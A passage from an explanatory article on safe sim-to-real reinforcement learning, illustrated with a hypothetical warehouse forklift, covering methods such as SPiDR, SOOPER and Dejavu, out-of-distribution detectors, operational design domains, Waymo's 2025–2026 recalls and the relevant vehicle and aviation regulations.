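where v is the variance of the predictions, added up over all the state variables, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If eight versions agree on how a forklift will brake on a dry floor, the penalty is small. If on a wet floor some predict a stop and others a skid, the agent pays for going there even when it doesn't crash.

The researchers trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them on a remote-controlled race car in five trials and a Unitree Go1 robot in ten. SPiDR kept the average safety cost within its limit on both machines. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR's more cautious policy also scored better on the race car, because the domain-randomised policy often overshot its target. On the Go1, another method, RAMU, followed its commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed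 every trial without falling.

These are good results, but ten trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 26%. The penalty also depends on how much predictions differ between versions of one simulator. If every version treats pallets as rigid, they will all predict that the pallet doesn't bend, and v will be zero. The formal guarantee therefore assumes that the physical machine doesn't differ too much from the simulated ones.

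*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) criticises worst-case methods, including SPiDR, as overly conservative, and proposes adjusting the policy's level of risk while it operates. In their own tests, As and colleagues found little loss of performance, though they accept that an agent may avoid safe states.

Like a penalty for crashing, the uncertainty penalty keeps the agent away from states that a developer may want to study. A separate agent can explore those states.

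### Learning more after the transfer

Espinosa Leal and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the physical agent should continue to learn after its virtual training. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a way to do this cautiously, called SOOPER. It starts with a conservative policy from a simulator or from existing data. A new policy then explores on the physical machine, and the software checks every action before the machine takes it. The action goes ahead only if

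cost so far + worst plausible future cost < safety budget,

where the future cost assumes that the conservative policy takes over straight afterwards. Say the budget is 10 and the forklift has used 4. If the worst plausible future cost is 5, it may continue. If it is 7, the conservative policy takes over.

Data from the machine gradually improve a learned model of its behaviour, and the new policy practises in that model. A practice run ends if the conservative policy would have taken over, so the new policy learns good routes that don't trigger a takeover. As the model improves, the worst plausible cost falls and the agent can explore further.

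Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small physical race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a target. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety limit throughout learning and, once trained, earned about twice the reward of the conservative policy. SOOPER's safety guarantee requires a starting policy that is already safe on the physical machine and a model with correct uncertainty estimates, and a simulator that differs greatly from the physical machine may provide neither.

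Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, take a different approach with a method called Dejavu. A safe policy is already running the physical machine, and a simulator produces a candidate to replace it. Dejavu estimates how costly the candidate would be from recordings of the current policy, before the candidate has taken a single physical action. It does this by importance sampling, with a weight for each step equal to

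probability that the candidate takes the action / probability that the current policy takes it.

The weights multiply over the run. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the current policy to take each action, the weight is about 6 after ten steps and about 80 million after 100, so a single run could dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and its example training method discourages the candidate from differing much from the current policy. The candidate is deployed only when the upper confidence limit on its average cost falls below the safety limit.

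A system that tests new policies for years will eventually approve a bad one by luck, unless the tests get stricter. In the simplest version of the scheme, the first test may use half of the total allowed chance of a mistake, the next a sixth, the next a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

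The simulator's accuracy doesn't affect this guarantee. A poor simulator only produces candidates that need more physical data to pass, or that never pass. Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with other methods in three benchmark tasks, each with a deliberately optimistic simulator. Dejavu stayed within its limits and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR. But the "physical" environments were also simulations, and in two of the tasks the data budget was 10 million steps, which would take 185 hours of driving at the forklift's rate of 15 decisions a second.

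Dejavu can't assess actions that the current policy never takes, because importance sampling can only reweight what the recordings contain. Both Dejavu and SOOPER define "safe" as keeping the average cost below a limit, so a forklift with a limit of one collision in 1,000 runs would count as safe if it had one collision in 2,000.

Stopping is a simpler option for some machines, and suits a forklift in an empty aisle much better than a drone in the air. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) trains a policy from demonstrations to recognise when its surroundings behave too differently from those it learned in, and to stop. The guarantee does not depend on any assumption about how large the difference is.

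### Tests of whether virtual results predict physical ones

Developers can also measure the gap directly by running the same policies in both environments. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained Veo 2, a video model, further on robot recordings so that it could generate the images that would follow from the current camera images and a series of planned movements. They then compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of a two-armed robot, covering eight versions of its policy and five tasks.

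In familiar conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best policy, predicted and physical success rates correlated at 0.86 across these changes. If that figure rests on four points, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong about 14% of the time. The ranking error was 0.06, so when the simulator put two conditions in the wrong order, their physical success rates were usually close.

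A good ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but it can't establish how safe the chosen policy is. If a simulator halved every success rate, its results would correlate perfectly with the physical ones and rank the policies in the right order, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score 45%.

The study's search for unsafe behaviour is its most relevant part for dangerous states. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on the keyboard. The researchers set up both scenes with physical props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. The simulation had therefore revealed real faults without endangering anyone. However, these examples don't establish how many dangers the simulator misses. The runs lasted only eight seconds, contact with small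 objects was often unrealistic, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere. The abstract of *WorldGym*, a similar system, reports a high correlation between success rates in a generated world and in the physical world.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) is the company's own account of a system that reconstructs physical tasks in simulation. Its staff record the robot, the objects and the surroundings, build an interactive copy, and check it by running the same movements in the copy and the physical setup. Robots then train in thousands of variations. To test how well the simulation predicts physical results, the company had policies pass a cube from one robot arm to another. It ran 2,000 simulated and 100 physical trials for each saved version of a policy, half with the cube in familiar positions and half with it in unfamiliar ones. World Labs says that the policies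 ranked in the same order in both settings and that the regions of success and failure were similar.

With only 50 physical trials in each half, a measured success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that a good policy beats a bad one, but not to rank two that are nearly equal. World Labs argues that a useful simulation doesn't have to match physical success rates exactly, as long as it leads to the same decisions. That is reasonable for choosing which policy to try next, but deciding whether to let a machine work near people also requires knowing the failure rate itself.

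The company also reports that policies trained without any physical data handled cables, test tubes, markers and pencils on physical robots. Five tasks each ran for an hour without human intervention, but for any one task, that result is compatible with needing help every 20 minutes on average.

### Plasma and cooling

The best-known physical success came in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind and EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, trained a neural network in a simulator to control the 19 magnetic coils of EPFL's tokamak. A *tokamak* is a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma in place for nuclear fusion research. Degrave, Felici and colleagues report in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* that the network then ran the physical machine without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept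 two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

The network adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second. With that many steps, an ε of 0.001 would allow almost any difference between simulation and experiment after just one second of plasma. The network still succeeded, which shows that the worst case can greatly overstate the actual difference. The plasma chamber was also easier to simulate than a warehouse, because physicists know the equations for the magnetic fields well and no people move through the chamber.

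To deal with the reality gap, the developers also varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training and modelled delays and sensor noise. They used penalties and ended episodes early to keep the agent out of states they knew the simulator modelled poorly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a policy can transfer from the parts of a simulator that its developers trust, but it doesn't show whether lessons from the parts the agent was trained to avoid would also transfer.

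A 2023 follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. New experiments on the same tokamak supported the simulated results. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems to apply simulation and reinforcement learning to a larger tokamak, SPARC.

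*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how Meta trained an agent in a physics-based simulator of a data centre to decide how much air the fans should supply. In a pilot at one of Meta's sites, the fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water. The temperature in a large building changes slowly compared with the state of a plasma or a skidding truck, so operators have more time to notice a mistake and take over. The average savings don't show how the agent would handle a failed fan during a heatwave.

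## Using coverage to decide where an agent may operate

A developer who trusts a simulator in only some conditions can restrict the machine to those where the evidence is good. The permitted conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, make up its *operational design domain* (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, except during severe storms.

To turn a coverage record into an ODD, the developer states the domain, matches the tested cells against it, and removes the cells that the agent failed or never entered. After deployment, the developer must also detect when the machine leaves the domain and return each new failure to the simulator. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show how several of these steps can go wrong on public roads.

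### From tested cells to permitted conditions

The developer should write the ODD in the same variables as the log, so that every permitted condition corresponds to a known set of cells. Suppose the forklift's final policy passed its tests in 1,900 of the 2,000 cells, failed in 40, and never entered the other 60, which combine high speed, a heavy load and a wet floor. The ODD can then include at most the 1,900 cells where it passed.

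Most ODDs are lists of separate limits, and these can let the missing cells back in. For example, "speeds up to 4 metres per second, loads up to 2,000 kilograms, wet or dry floors" permits full speed with a full load on a wet floor. The developer can shut out the 60 untested cells with any of these speed limits:

| Limit of 2.8 metres per second applies | Cells excluded | Tested cells lost |
|---|---|---|
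| On the wettest floor with more than 1,200 kilograms | 60 | 0 |
| On the wettest floor with any load | 150 | 90 |
| Everywhere | 600 | 540 |

A machine can use more of its tested domain if it can measure its own situation better. The first rule lets the truck operate in every tested cell, but the truck has to measure its load and the floor's grip at every moment, and grip is hard to measure before the truck brakes. The last rule needs only a speed governor, but it makes the truck slow on every dry floor in the building.

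A truck can also enter an excluded cell because the floor changes. A fully loaded truck moving at 4 metres per second is inside the ODD on a dry floor, but leaves it if it rolls onto a wet patch. If it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, to keep the load on the forks, it needs about 4.1 metres to slow to 2.8 metres per second. It therefore has to detect the patch from more than four metres away, or stay below 2.8 metres per second wherever there could be an undetected patch. The developer has to exclude the untested states and also the tested states from which the truck can't avoid entering them.

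When an agent fails at work, the developer recreates the moment in the simulator, varies the speed, load and grip around it, retrains the policy and tests the new version. The tests need to cover more than the repaired cells, because retraining can undo skills elsewhere. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated version of this loop, in which a program called the Critic looks for poor driving in millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated ones. This leaves engineers free to work on the most complex cases.

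### Detecting unfamiliar states during operation

When states are defined by measured variables, a lookup can detect whether the agent has left the permitted states. The truck works out its current cell 15 times a second and slows down if the cell isn't on the permitted list. A camera image has no cell to look up, so developers use detectors that estimate how much an input differs from the training data.

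Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) presented a well-known one, ODIN, in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. It works with a network that sorts images into classes. The network gives each class i a score fᵢ, and ODIN converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ/T) / Σ e^(fⱼ/T).

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it, for example to 1,000, evens out the probabilities and makes familiar images easier to separate from unfamiliar ones. ODIN also changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the highest probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images. If the highest probability is still below a threshold, ODIN treats the image as unfamiliar.

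The researchers tested ODIN on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and lorries, and mixed in photographs from a different collection. They set the threshold so that ODIN accepted 95% of the familiar images and wrongly flagged the other 5%. It missed 4.3% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 34.7% when the researchers used the network's ordinary probabilities with the same rate of false alarms.

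Those error rates would still make the detector hard to use on a forklift. If one in 1,000 of the truck's 54,000 images an hour is unfamiliar, a detector with ODIN's error rates would catch about 52 of the 54 unfamiliar images each hour and raise about 2,700 false alarms. About 98% of its alarms would be false, so the drivers would soon switch it off.

The developer could require five alarms in a row, but successive images are almost identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next four as well. If the errors were independent, this rule would nearly eliminate false alarms and still catch about 80% of unfamiliar scenes that lasted for five images. A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it makes the detector miss more unfamiliar scenes.

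ODIN's test was also easier than the forklift's problem in one respect, because the unfamiliar photographs came from a different collection and the researchers tuned the settings using examples of unfamiliar images. On the forklift, a wet floor and a full pallet each look familiar, and a single image doesn't show speed. An image detector could therefore accept every frame even when the truck has never practised that combination of floor, load and speed.

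Unfamiliar inputs aren't always dangerous, so some researchers measure how well a detector predicts failure. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and colleagues (2020) did this in a driving simulator. Their detector, SelfOracle, compresses each camera image, tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is unusually poor. It predicted 77% of the driving failures up to six seconds in advance.

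Waymo also uses a different kind of monitor, a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This check doesn't depend on whether the scene is familiar, but it needs a rule or prediction that applies. For example, it can stop a car from entering flood water only if it identifies that particular water as a reason to stop.

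### The flood recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, but nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for slowing but not stopping at potentially uncrossable flooded lanes on higher-speed roads. It reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

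The car detected the flood water and slowed down, which was better than continuing at full speed, but it didn't stop. A coverage measure that counted only whether the software had detected flood water would have scored this event as a success. A test would have caught the fault only if it combined deep water with a faster road and checked whether the car stopped.

As an interim remedy, Waymo made the ODD smaller on the day of the incident, changing the system's "approved scope of operation" through weather controls and map edits. Nobody knows in advance exactly which roads will flood, so Waymo excluded times and places with an elevated risk of a flooded, higher-speed road. This also excludes some roads that stay dry.

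Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on May 6, and NHTSA told the company to describe the remedy in an amended report. The restriction was aimed at faster roads. In November, a storm left several Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco.

### Construction zones on freeways

When a company puts an excluded condition back into an agent's operating domain, the agent may fail there, as Waymo's cars did in freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of and respond to closures.

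On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is another failure of response, because a car can detect the cones and still enter the closed lane if it ranks another hazard as worse.

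Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles over the 13 entries into construction zones. New software recognized these zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on June 25.

It lasted less than five months. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported from the new recall documents that eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". A department spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* pointed out that the latest incidents came after corrective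 action for those in May. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and is still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Eleven entries without a collision are somewhat reassuring, but by the same arithmetic as the rule of three, they are compatible with a collision in almost a quarter of entries.

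Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 13 times before the June software and 11 times after it, so the problem was not solved when Waymo reopened the freeways. These counts can't show whether the software helped, because the recall documents don't give the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly in each period.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about people directing traffic by hand. In one collision, a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The relevant state included an instruction given a few moments earlier, which was no longer in the current camera images. Waymo finished the software update for this recall on November 6.

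### School buses

The clearest explanation of how a combination can fail comes from the December 2025 recall of 3,067 Waymo vehicles. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to two parts of the software. An older feature kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and had not caused the problem by itself. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

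Even if the tests of the older feature with the earlier predictions were thorough and accurate, they provided no evidence about the new release, so a state counted as covered in July was effectively untested in September.

The same point complicates an inference NHTSA made when it opened its first investigation in October 2025. The agency noted that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. That is reasonable if all miles are alike. But by Waymo's account, the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Nearly all of the 100 million miles were driven before that release.

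Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, issued between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, rare enough to go unnoticed in an average over all miles. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed would be more useful, but the filing doesn't give the number of stopped buses they encountered.

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but that the Austin school district counted five more incidents that month. The district eventually documented 19 violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on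 while a student was crossing.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

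The immediate cause of at least one later incident was different: a remote assistant's wrong answer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), published by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

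Here the car did much of what a good runtime detector should do. It detected that it needed help, waited and sent the right question, but the human fallback failed. A developer who relies on people to handle unfamiliar states has to test those people too, with the screens, delays and workload they will have in operation, and count their errors as errors of the system.

### Whether these were coverage gaps

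The filings don't establish that Waymo's simulations had missed the situations its software handled badly in these incidents. They describe defects, dates and remedies, but not which situations the company had simulated, which it had used for training or how the software had scored.

The flood incident has at least three possible explanations. Waymo may never have simulated deep water on a 40 mph road, which would be a gap in coverage. It may have simulated such a road but made the water too easy to drive through, which would be a flaw in the simulator rather than in coverage. Or the software may have done badly in simulation, and the company may have judged the situation too rare to hold back a release. An outsider couldn't tell which explanation was right from the incident alone. The flood scene that Waymo published in February doesn't help, because it shows only that the company could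 generate one.

Waymo would need new scenarios in the first case, better physics in the second and a stricter release rule in the third. A regulator would have to ask for the test records to find out which case applied.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's general reply is that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 55 fewer with serious injuries or worse. Given the 95% reduction mentioned earlier, that implies about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

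The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. This avoids arguments over blame, and probably makes the company's results look worse than a count of only the crashes its cars caused.

Outside assessments reach similar conclusions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's driverless miles, so a poor result there would barely change the national figure. Quartz (2026) reports that research on Waymo's record, including work with the insurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review. It also notes two limits: the cars drive only on urban roads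 that Waymo has mapped in advance, and the worst crashes are rare.

This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than average drivers on the streets they normally use. It doesn't resolve the concerns behind the recalls, because crash statistics don't record a car passing a school bus or driving through a construction zone unless it crashes. Waymo has also described its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so the comparison offers little help in judging the cars' safety on freeways.

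A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a cluster of failures in one combination of conditions. There is then good reason to let the cars keep driving but keep them out of that combination until someone has fixed the problem. Waymo's restrictions on flooded roads and freeways follow this logic.

### What regulators and standards ask of virtual tests

In the Waymo cases, US regulators acted mainly after failures on the road. California also controls Waymo's permit, and the state's freeway ban will stay in place until the company shows that its corrections work. European and international rules call for more evidence beforehand, including evidence about the simulator itself.

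EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer may use virtual tests, but has to show that its simulation tools are credible. The regulation breaks this down into five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can simulate and the risks of relying on them
- accuracy, or how well they reproduce physical data
- correctness, or how sound their data and algorithms are
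- usability, including the training and experience their users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well they suit this vehicle and its ODD.

For a forklift simulator, a developer would have to provide physical braking tests to compare with the simulated ones, and state which conditions the physical tests did not cover. If nobody had tested a physical forklift's braking on the wettest floor, the simulated runs there would rely on extrapolation.

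The regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night. The credibility of the simulations therefore matters a great deal.

The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries share. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. UN guidelines for automated driving in general combine virtual, track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch, all based on a catalogue of scenarios. A broader UN regulation, drafted for adoption in 2026, adds a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough within its operational design domain (ODD), with evidence for each step. Combining methods matters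 because they have different weaknesses. Virtual tests can cover many combinations of conditions, track tests can check some of them with real tyres, and monitoring can reveal combinations that nobody listed.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. The flooded Waymo car is an example, since its sensors and brakes could have been working perfectly. The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers should reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the vehicle's design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

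State coverage helps with only part of that search. The developer can use it to list the forklift's 60 empty cells, but not to find dangers that depend on an unlogged variable such as fork height.

Aviation has the most direct requirement on data. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, developers should define an ODD for the learned component and show that their data are complete and representative of it. The guidance also calls for monitoring the range of each input and the distribution of inputs during operation. Checking only the ranges would miss the forklift's untested combination of speed, load and grip, because each value is within its limits.

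That guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which developers assemble the data, but not yet reinforcement learning. An agent that explores produces its own data, and the mix changes whenever its policy changes. A log full of deliberate skids may be complete but not representative, so the developer would need to report both how often each condition occurs in use and how often the agent practised it.

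None of these documents sets a percentage of states that an agent must visit. That seems wise, because a developer can easily change the percentage by redefining the cells. The documents call for an argument about a particular system in particular conditions, and a coverage figure can be part of the evidence.

### What a checkable claim must state

A regulator or a warehouse manager cannot check the claim "The agent covered 97% of the state space" by itself. The table uses invented details to show what the forklift's developer would have to add to it.

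| The claim must state | Forklift example |
|---|---|
| The versions of the policy and simulator | Policy 12 in simulator 3; a change to either requires new tests |
| The variables and their ranges | Speed, distance, load and grip, in 2,000 cells; fork height isn't logged, so the truck travels only with its forks down |
| The total behind the percentage | All 2,000 cells, including any that seem unreachable |
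| What counts as tested | 100 independent runs of the final policy from random points in the cell |
| What counts as a pass | No collision and no dropped load in any run, which limits the failure rate in a cell to about 3% |
| The results, including gaps | 1,900 cells passed, 40 failed and 60 untested, with a list of each |
| How often each condition occurs in use | Shares of working time from three months of site records |
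| The physical evidence | Braking tests in 30 cells, none of them on the wettest floor |
| How the machine stays inside the domain | A speed governor and a moisture sensor, with the sensor's measured rates of false alarms and misses |
| What happens after an alarm | The truck stops and calls a supervisor, whose error rate the developer has also measured |
| How new failures change the claim | Any collision or dropped load closes the cell until the new policy passes |

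A manager can see two problems in the table that the 97% figure doesn't show. A failure rate of up to 3% is far too high for a truck working near people, so the developer would need many more runs in the busiest cells. The missing braking tests are also a good reason to keep the truck off the wettest floor for now.

An outsider with the policy, the simulator and the list of cells could also check the results without repeating all of them. If the developer had wrongly marked 5% of the cells as passed, a random sample of 60 cells would include at least one of those errors about 95% of the time. Rerunning 100 tests in each sampled cell would take about 33 hours on one simulator, at 20 seconds a test.
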